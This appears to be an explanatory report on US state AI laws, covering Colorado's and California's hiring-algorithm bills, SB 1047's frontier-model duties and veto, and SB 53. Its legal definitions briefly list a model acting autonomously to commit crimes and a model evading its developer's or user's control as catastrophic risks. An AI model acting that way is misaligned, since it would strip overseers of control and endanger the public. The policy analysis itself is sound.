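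In 2023, California's committee staff read "controlling factor" more broadly than its critics did. AB 331 did not define the phrase, and staff suggested that a factor is controlling if a significantly different output would have changed the decision. Their example was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a home-loan application. In April 2024, after critics called "controlling" too high a bar, the bill's author replaced it with "substantial," but she still wanted to exclude algorithms too minor to alter an outcome.

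Colorado also used the term *substantial factor*. A Senate Judiciary Committee amendment defined it as a factor that assists in making a decision and can alter its outcome. The final law added that an AI system must have generated the factor. It expressly included any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person "used as a basis" for the decision.

A résumé-ranking tool shows why this wording matters. Suppose a tool scores 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 40 résumés. The other 360 applicants lose their chance because of their scores. Under the committee staff's reading, the score is a controlling factor for them. An employer could respond that the recruiter was free to open any résumé and that the vendor sells the tool as an aid to human judgment. The table uses the most natural reading of each text, although lawyers could contest several entries.

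| How the employer uses AI | "Controlling factor", and marketed for such decisions | "Substantial factor", and marketed for such decisions | "Substantial factor", with no marketing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects low scorers with no human review | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A hiring tool ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 40 | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
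| A recruiter reads every résumé with the tool's score beside it | Probably not covered | Covered if the score could change the outcome | Covered if the score could change the outcome |
| A recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the résumés | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software only copies degrees and dates into a form | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first column covers AB 331 and the original AB 2930, the second covers AB 2930 after April 2024, and the third covers the June version of AB 2930 and Colorado's law. The marketing test attracted less attention than the word "controlling", but dropping it extended coverage to every employer that improvises a decision tool from a general-purpose chatbot.

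### Developers, exempt software, trade secrets and enforcement

A customer can also count as a *developer* if it changes the product in certain ways. In Colorado, a firm that deliberately modifies an AI system becomes a developer if the change creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. An employer could easily create such a risk by retraining a résumé tool on its own past hires. Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool was not rating candidates in a gender-neutral way. Amazon had built the tool for itself, so under these bills it would have been both developer and deployer. Colorado's law excuses such a firm from writing the developer's documentation unless it supplies the system to an unaffiliated company.

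In Colorado, a developer must guard against discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has a narrower duty than the maker of a hiring tool, and an employer that used the chatbot to rank applicants against the maker's wishes would carry most of the responsibility.

The law also exempts a list of technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, firewalls, spell-checkers and some chatbots, unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Only systems that meet that condition are high-risk in the first place, so the list exempts very little. It seems to have served mainly to reassure business groups, which were complaining that the definition of AI could cover all software. The exemption for a "narrow procedural task" could matter more because it has no substantial-factor condition. A vendor might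 argue that sorting résumés is merely procedural, and the law does not define the phrase.

All the main bills protected trade secrets. In Colorado, a deployer may withhold them from an applicant but must tell the applicant that it is withholding information and give a basis. California's Senate committee thought companies claimed trade secrecy too readily, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to add a similar rule to AB 2930. Colorado's attorney general can demand a developer's documentation and a deployer's assessments. Companies may mark the contents as trade secrets, and the public cannot obtain these documents through an open-records request.

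Colorado gave BSA the enforcement terms it had sought in California, with a single state enforcer and no private lawsuits. California's AB 2930 gave enforcement powers to the attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel and some city lawyers, and later to the Civil Rights Department. Critics told The Record that state attorneys general lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace.

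### Colorado's SB 24-205 as enacted

Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez had worked with Maroney on matching bills that other states could copy. When Lamont's threat ended Connecticut's effort, Rodriguez went ahead alone.

The Colorado General Assembly passed the act with an effective date of February 1, 2026. Developers and deployers must both use reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination. A developer must also publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks. If a developer learns that one of these systems has probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

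Deployers have more duties, including a risk-management program, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly check of each system for discrimination. In the hiring example, the employer would tell applicants about the tool before the decision. A rejected applicant would receive the main reasons, including how the tool contributed and what kinds of data it used. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. Separately, a company that offers the public an AI system to talk to must disclose that the system is AI, unless this is obvious.

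Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff are exempt from the risk management program and the impact assessment if they don't train the system on their own data and meet some further conditions. They must still notify applicants, give them reasons and offer an appeal. Insurers covered by Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, as do banks whose regulators impose equivalent requirements.

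The act presumes that firms that follow it used reasonable care. It also gives a company accused of a violation an *affirmative defense*, which defeats the claim if the company can prove it. The company must show that it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk. The framework can be the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. A firm that followed the federal guidance but never noticed that its résumé tool was discriminating could not use this defense. The defense works only against the attorney general and would not block a discrimination suit like Mobley's under other laws.

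The bill lost several provisions before it passed. The version introduced in April (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) also covered generative AI systems, gave district attorneys a role in enforcement and allowed 60 days to fix some violations before a lawsuit. BSA had asked senators to strike the section on general-purpose models, and the final act does not include it. Losing the 60-day period was a setback for business, and the affirmative defense only partly made up for it, because it requires a firm to discover the problem itself.

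### The lobbying and the governor's reservations

Many technology companies moved from opposing the Colorado bill to seeking amendments, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Ruthie Barko of TechNet said that she and other industry leaders had improved the bill by working with its sponsors, but that most of their concerns remained. Governor Jared Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to have the bill set up a task force instead. The attorney general's office testified that the bill might contain too few safeguards. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, with about half a dozen Democrats opposed, and the Senate gave final approval the same day.

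Opponents then turned to the governor. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies in the state, called the process "rushed" in a letter to Polis that it shared with The Colorado Sun (2024). It objected especially to the right of appeal, arguing that rejected applicants would not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them and so could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". This is a fair description, but the law's supporters could reply that applicants who cannot see inside the software have no other way to find out whether it discriminated. The Consumer Technology Association also urged Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

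Governor Polis signed the act on May 17 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he praised its aim of preventing discrimination but warned that a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules could deter competition. He hoped for a federal law and asked legislators to improve the act during the 21 months before it was due to take effect. A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), business groups thanked him for sharing their concerns and said that "the overwhelming majority" of them remained unaddressed. Colorado replaced the act in 2026.

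Workday congratulated Polis. Morse called the law "a critical first step" and hoped other states would align with it, but agreed it could be improved. Workday also said it had not engaged with Colorado legislators.

### Standard setting or weak rules first?

Enterprise firms may have supported these bills because they wanted workable rules for a technology their customers did not yet trust. Workday told California legislators that AB 2930 would build public trust in AI. The duties it backed were real, since Workday would have had to test its products for bias and give the results to a regulator on request. The trade associations that opposed these bills outright evidently did not consider them harmless. Workday's praise for Colorado's law is the best evidence of its good faith, because that law used the broader "substantial factor" test and let the attorney general write further rules.

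Scherer and other civil-liberties advocates saw Workday's campaign as an attempt to establish weak rules before stronger ones could pass. The Record compared the campaign with Amazon's earlier promotion of industry-friendly privacy laws, which became a model for several states. Workday's draft let companies assess themselves, did not require independent audits and gave workers no right to sue. Asked how the public could hold companies to account without audits, Workday said impact assessments were a "tried and tested tool". Scherer countered that a company that assesses itself has an interest in the result.

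Workday withdrew its full endorsement of AB 2930 after legislators strengthened the bill, which gives some support to this second view. But the amendments also shifted work from deployers to developers, and a vendor could object to that in good faith while still wanting regulation. BSA's and Workday's positions were fairly consistent throughout. They accepted duties to assess and document their systems, and they resisted wording that left them open to lawsuits or covered software that only assists a human decision.

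Scherer eventually defended Colorado's law, though he disliked its enforcement provisions, small-business exemption and trade-secret protections. He told The Colorado Sun that he could not have hoped for a better bill, because it grew out of model legislation drafted by "an HR tech company."

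## California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California on February 7, 2024, and rewrote it several times over the next six months. Unlike Colorado's law, which covered AI systems based on the decisions customers used them to make, the bill covered the most powerful models regardless of use and placed duties on the few companies able to train them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic negotiated over it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

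### The bill as introduced

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. Wiener told senators that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as much, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

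The text defined a *hazardous capability* as one that would make any of the following much easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other threats of comparable severity

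Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. If so, it could make a *positive safety determination*, which it certified to the state under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the planned tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and specify the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The developer then had to test the finished model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained.

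The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and have a senior executive certify compliance every year. The original version mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate", which left them optional. It barred companies from stopping employees from reporting violations to the attorney general, or from punishing them for it.

A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications, issue safety guidance that developers would have to follow, and charge fees to fund its work. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could order the company to delete the model.

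Many of the bill's requirements resembled what the leading labs said they already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when they found them. Companies could rewrite these policies at will and ignore them without penalty. SB 1047 would have limited such changes and allowed penalties for noncompliance.

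### Regulating uses or regulating models

Google and Meta wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for this publicly in June 2024. Lacourt (2024) reported in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* that the bill had caused a stir at Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their associations had objected earlier. The nine opponents that the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed in April were all industry associations, including TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress.

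A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk. The coalition said that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks" than large ones, so the bill would miss small malicious models and burden large responsible ones. Chamber of Progress called the threats "speculative fiction". Committee staff answered that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

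Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, although its performance on any single task is harder to predict. He therefore treated crossing the threshold as a reason to test a model, not as proof that it was dangerous.

The disagreement is mostly about which harms a law is meant to prevent. A résumé-ranking tool does harm when an employer uses it to reject people unfairly, and the employer can check for that. Someone making a biological weapon is already committing a serious crime, so another rule against that use would add little, but the developer can test the model before release and train it to refuse. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that a court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas a developer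 can train an AI system to avoid helping with destructive acts. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that restrictions on use would be unenforceable once people had a dangerous system.

The companies had a fair point about breadth. A model trained with 10^26 operations would be used almost entirely for harmless work, such as summarizing email, and its developer would owe the same duties regardless. No developer can foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose product. But although these groups preferred regulating uses, several of the associations, and later Google, also opposed AB 2930, a bill in the same session that regulated the use of automated decisions. Google objected to the bill's wording, so its opposition does not prove bad faith. BSA, which had backed Colorado's rules on high-risk uses, was more consistent.

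### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

Companies that release *open-weight* models, especially Meta, had a more specific complaint. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Many startups *fine-tune* such models, training them a little further on new data for a particular purpose. Meta warned that SB 1047 would discourage companies from publishing models by making them responsible for what strangers did with those models.

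The shutdown rule caused the most alarm. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without saying which person. On a broad reading, a developer would have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines, which is impossible with published weights. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the rule would stop companies from publishing models, and that liability should fall on the user who intended harm.

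In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the shutdown definition so that a developer had to be able to shut down only what it controlled, and could build the switch into its own hardware instead of the model. The liability problem remained. Every version of the bill required a developer to consider what others might do by modifying its model, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass-casualty harm. A company that publishes weights cannot later withdraw them or add safeguards, so this duty would always weigh more heavily on Meta than on OpenAI, which kept its most capable models on its own servers. Supporters wanted the duty to weigh more heavily on companies that published the weights of dangerous models.

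The other difficulty was deciding when a fine-tuned model stops being the original developer's responsibility and becomes the fine-tuner's. Wiener and the committees changed the answer three times:

| Version of SB 1047 | When a firm that fine-tuned a covered model took on the developer's duties |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Never, because every modified copy counted as a derivative of the original |
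| June 5 | When fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computation that had trained the original |
| June 18 | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Late August | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

The June committee doubted that its own threshold would work. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text). OpenAI told customers that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. Under the 3 × 10^25 threshold, the original developer would remain responsible until someone had added nearly a third of the computation that a covered model needed. Staff were not sure any developer could guarantee a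 model's safety across that range, so they let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold starting in 2027.

The $10 million cost minimum added in August helped fine-tuners less than it appeared to. The bill's sponsors estimated that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so the minimum would make no difference until computing prices had fallen by two thirds. The same amendment also seems to have introduced a drafting mistake. The final text defines a derivative as a fine-tuned copy that stays below the computation threshold but costs more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court might still have held the original developer to the duty, elsewhere in the bill, to plan for such changes.

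No version of the bill threatened small firms that adapted existing models, although many people in the public debate assumed otherwise. Each rule that spared fine-tuners left more responsibility with the company that had published the weights. Startups and Meta opposed the bill together, but their interests conflicted on this point.

### Startups and the cost threshold

Startup investors led the public campaign against the bill. More than 140 founders signed a letter, organized by Y Combinator, that objected to holding toolmakers liable when others misuse their products. The founders warned that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake in a safety certification would not have qualified. A startup's lawyer might still have advised against signing a statement about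 a technology nobody fully understands.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken the country's technological lead and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in a competitive industry. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies because it placed many duties on newcomers training their own models but few on anyone building on an existing one.

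Wiener replied that the duties applied only to the very few companies training models that cost more than $100 million. That limit, which would have exempted a typical startup, was not in the February text, but he had added it by early June. It replaced the test based on a model's performance, which the Chamber of Commerce coalition had called uncertain and committee staff had called unclear. Under the June committee's version, the new agency could adjust the computation threshold, but only the legislature could lower the dollar figure.

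The investors' better argument was that the bill would hurt startups indirectly if it persuaded Meta to stop releasing the free models they build on. It is hard to judge how likely that was, because the bill never took effect and no open-weight model came near the threshold at the time.

An earlier version of the bill included pricing rules meant to help startups. They would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawfully discriminating between customers. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, said Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing and large models that smaller firms needed, and could favor their own partners. Anthropic asked legislators to delete the rules, saying they were unrelated to catastrophic risk, and they are not in the final text.

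### OpenAI's case for federal regulation

OpenAI's objection was about who should regulate. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely, but that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle. It argued that states hiring their own specialists would compete with the federal government for scarce experts and weaken the national effort. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It thought states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centers and power plants.

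Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to the state bodies that would enforce the bill, but it did not call any particular safety duty unworkable or propose different wording. The threat that companies would leave California was also weak, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained and did not require it to have its headquarters in the state. Moving to Texas would not obviously have freed a company from the bill.

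In a letter to Newsom on the same day, Anthropic (2024) agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because the company expected AI systems to be open to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. It added that California could meanwhile use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The final bill partly reflected this by requiring developers to consider federal guidance, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

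OpenAI had cited Biden's executive order and three congressional bills it had endorsed as evidence that the federal government was already acting. None of the bills passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order the same month. The principle that the federal government should lead may still be sound, but in practice OpenAI was asking California to wait for federal rules that were not adopted.

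Several California Democrats in Congress sided with OpenAI. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned that companies might not release models in the state. After Wiener amended the bill in August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker that it was clearer and more flexible but still had "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, also opposed the bill. Their opposition gave Newsom a reason, independent of the technology companies, to veto it.

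### Support from Musk, lab employees and scientists

The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, along with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The April list of supporters included a few AI startups, such as Imbue and Elicit.

Elon Musk's endorsement in late August was a surprise, and he called it a "tough call" (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*). It was consistent with his earlier statements, as he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. It also put him at less of a disadvantage than it might have, since xAI was behind OpenAI and any slowdown would have affected his main rival at least as much.

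Some employees broke with their companies. On June 2, current and former staff of frontier labs published an open letter saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The letter did not mention SB 1047, but the June committee analysis of the bill opened with it. In August two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly criticized the company's opposition to the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. They were a small fraction of those companies' workers, but their letter matters as evidence because they knew how the labs worked and contradicted the stated position of several of their employers.

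Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, also backed the bill. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio said that systems above a certain capability level should undergo proper testing. Other prominent researchers, including LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, disagreed because they thought the bill would damage academic research and open models.

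### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

In June, the Assembly committee had made the bill stricter in some respects. It required outside audits from 2028 and abolished the self-certified exemption for safe models, after the Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that developers could not certify a model before training it. Senate staff had already explained that the bill let developers train without the certificate. The committee agreed that the arrangement made little sense, but it responded by giving every covered model the full set of duties, which the coalition had not wanted.

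Anthropic then registered as "support if amended". Its letter of July 23 said it did not support the current text but valued the bill's "safety core", the requirement that developers have safety protocols and be honest about them. It did not want the state to judge those protocols in advance, since the field had no settled best practices. Even Anthropic's own policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting, had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product. Under Anthropic's alternative, each company would write and publish its own protocol, and the state could act before any harm only if the company failed to have or follow one, lied about it, or created an imminent danger. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

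Anthropic's proposal would have changed the bill substantially. Under the June version, the attorney general could seek penalties whenever a developer's protocol fell short of the legal standard, even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic's version relied on the threat of lawsuits after harm occurred, which works poorly as a deterrent for the worst cases. A company whose product has killed thousands of people may have too little money to pay for the damage, and a developer that thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to spend on preventing it. Anthropic openly accepted the second point, describing skeptics' freedom to ignore risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", as an advantage.

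Wiener announced his amendments on August 15 as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the June version with the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

| Provision | June version | Final text | Who had asked | What Wiener kept or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer must take "reasonable care" | Anthropic | Kept the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
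| Penalties before harm | Available for any violation | Only if the violation causes death, injury or property loss, or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic | Kept court orders for any violation, before or after harm |
| State agency | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency makes the rules and a nine-member board approves them | Anthropic | Refused to limit the agency to raising the thresholds |
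| Perjury | Applies to false certifications | Removed | Anthropic; Y Combinator's signatories | Kept a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million | Anthropic, which wanted $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was higher | Refused the 10% alternative |

The change from "assurance" to "care" replaced an unfamiliar standard with the one courts use in ordinary negligence cases. If a developer ran every test its competitors run and found nothing, but someone discovered a year later that the model could help attack a power grid, the state could argue under the June wording that the tests had not provided assurance. Under the final wording, a court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable developer. It could consider the quality of the developer's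 protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Anthropic had asked for the protocol's quality to count.

News reports tended to overstate the change in enforcement. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was true of most penalties but not of injunctions. The February text had allowed injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat, with no such limit on penalties. The final text removed that limit from injunctions and applied it to most penalties. A state lawyer who thought a protocol inadequate could not have fined the company in advance but could have asked a judge to order improvements. Anthropic told Newsom that this power to seek injunctions was "still a vector for overreach".

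Wiener accepted several smaller requests. Companies would publish their protocols with sensitive parts removed, and the bill no longer named deletion of the model as a remedy. He refused others. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report safety incidents, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract people who were trying to fix the problem, but the bill kept the shorter deadline. It also kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the catch-all category of comparably severe harms. Anthropic wanted whistleblower protection to cover only direct employees who reported false statements or breaches of a protocol. The final text also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and protected anyone who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

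Amendments moved outside audits earlier but weakened them. The June text would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. The final text required a yearly audit from January 2026 and publication of a redacted report, but it did not require developers to get a certificate or adopt the auditor's recommendations.

No other company's requests can be matched so closely to the changes as Anthropic's. The match does not prove that Anthropic caused them, since other critics disliked the same clauses. But Wiener publicly credited the company, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quoted him as saying that the amendments did not "reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic". OpenAI, by its own account, had talked to his staff for months. It then opposed the bill for reasons that no amendment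 could address.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's new text was about halfway between the old version and the company's proposal. He said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this", and he did not ask the governor to sign it. He thought companies like his own could manage the compliance burden, and he blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he thought had been slow to remove unnecessary provisions.

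### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office announced slightly different counts, probably because legislators can add or change votes after the roll call. The amendments made the bill easier on companies but did not win over its opponents. Senate votes against it rose from one to nine as the campaign against it reached more legislators.

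The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill, as Pelosi and other members of Congress had already done. He vetoed it on September 29 and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). First, he wrote that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation instead of their actual risk, which might give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. Third, it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

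Newsom's first two reasons closely follow the companies' case for regulating uses of AI. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", almost the same claim the Chamber of Commerce coalition had made in April. His third reason resembles the coalition's request that California wait for federal standards bodies to finish their work. He also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills addressing specific known risks in the previous 30 days.

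Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said "California does not have a role" in regulating the technology's national-security implications, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention startups, open-weight models or companies leaving the state. He also did not discuss the injunctions, audits or reporting deadlines that had concerned Anthropic.

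Newsom's reasoning about smaller models is hard to reconcile with the bill's history. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a broader law, which the startup investors would have fought harder. The February text partly addressed his concern, because its performance test would have covered cheaper models as capable as the largest models of 2024. It would have missed specialized ones, such as a small model that designs toxins. Wiener dropped that test after industry called it too vague, and the fixed $100 million minimum that replaced it made the governor's criticism more accurate. The bill would also have let a state agency update the computation threshold every year from 2027, which Newsom did not mention when he asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

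The match in wording shows that the governor knew the companies' main argument and was willing to use it, but not that it persuaded him. He may have been more concerned about the industry's importance to California, or about the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. The legislature did not override the veto.

Newsom promised to work with legislators on another bill and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis of Wiener's next bill in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047, a harsher description than Amodei had given the governor a year earlier.

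## California's SB 53, 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would become its first chief global affairs officer. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Newsom signed Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish the measures they take to prevent catastrophes and to follow them.

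### The working group's report

The group was mainly concerned that AI developers know far more about the dangers of their models than outsiders do. It compared them to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The group wanted developers to disclose their risk assessments and safety measures and to report serious incidents to the government. It also wanted legislators to consider protecting employees who report dangers that break no existing law. Legislative staff quoted the group's report at length in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing.

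The group's principle of "trust but verify" paired disclosure with outside risk assessment, which it called "essential". It argued that developers do not fully understand their own technology, so their disclosures will always be incomplete. It cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted potentially irreversible harm, and thought independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

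The report changed the debate partly because Newsom had commissioned it. He had criticized SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, and would have found it hard to say the same of a bill that followed his own experts' advice. Industry groups could also use the report, because it endorsed no particular bill and some of its warnings supported their positions.

### How Wiener rebuilt the bill

Until July, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0, and the California Chamber of Commerce took no position on it. On July 8 Wiener added the disclosure duties. "This bill is not about liability, it's about transparency," he told the Assembly privacy committee a week later, according to the CalMatters transcript. The new text did not ban the release of dangerous models or require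 developers to be able to shut them down. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stressed that companies would write and publish their own safety protocols and then have to follow them.

Her committee made the bill stricter. Wiener agreed to require developers to disclose the capability thresholds they use to judge when a model has become dangerous, and to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one. He also accepted yearly audits from 2030 by outside firms, which would check whether developers had followed their own protocols. Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that the auditing industry was immature, and hoped that setting a date would create a market for auditors.

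Staff also mistakenly cited New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, as a precedent for audits. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out at the hearing that the version New York legislators had passed contained no audit requirement, as *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) had reported a few days earlier.

### Whom the law covers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model with a small amount of computation does not qualify, so the law largely avoids the dispute over fine-tuning that occupied Wiener throughout 2024.

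A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and supported languages, and report critical incidents. But the civil penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

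Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can do. At the July hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, worried about small companies that could raise $1 billion from investors. Such a company could train a frontier model before selling anything, yet would face only the lighter duties.

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

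- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, declines in share value, and information already available elsewhere in a similar form.

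### What covered companies must do

Under SB 53, a company with $2 billion in revenue, for example, must have a *frontier AI framework* on its website before it releases a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

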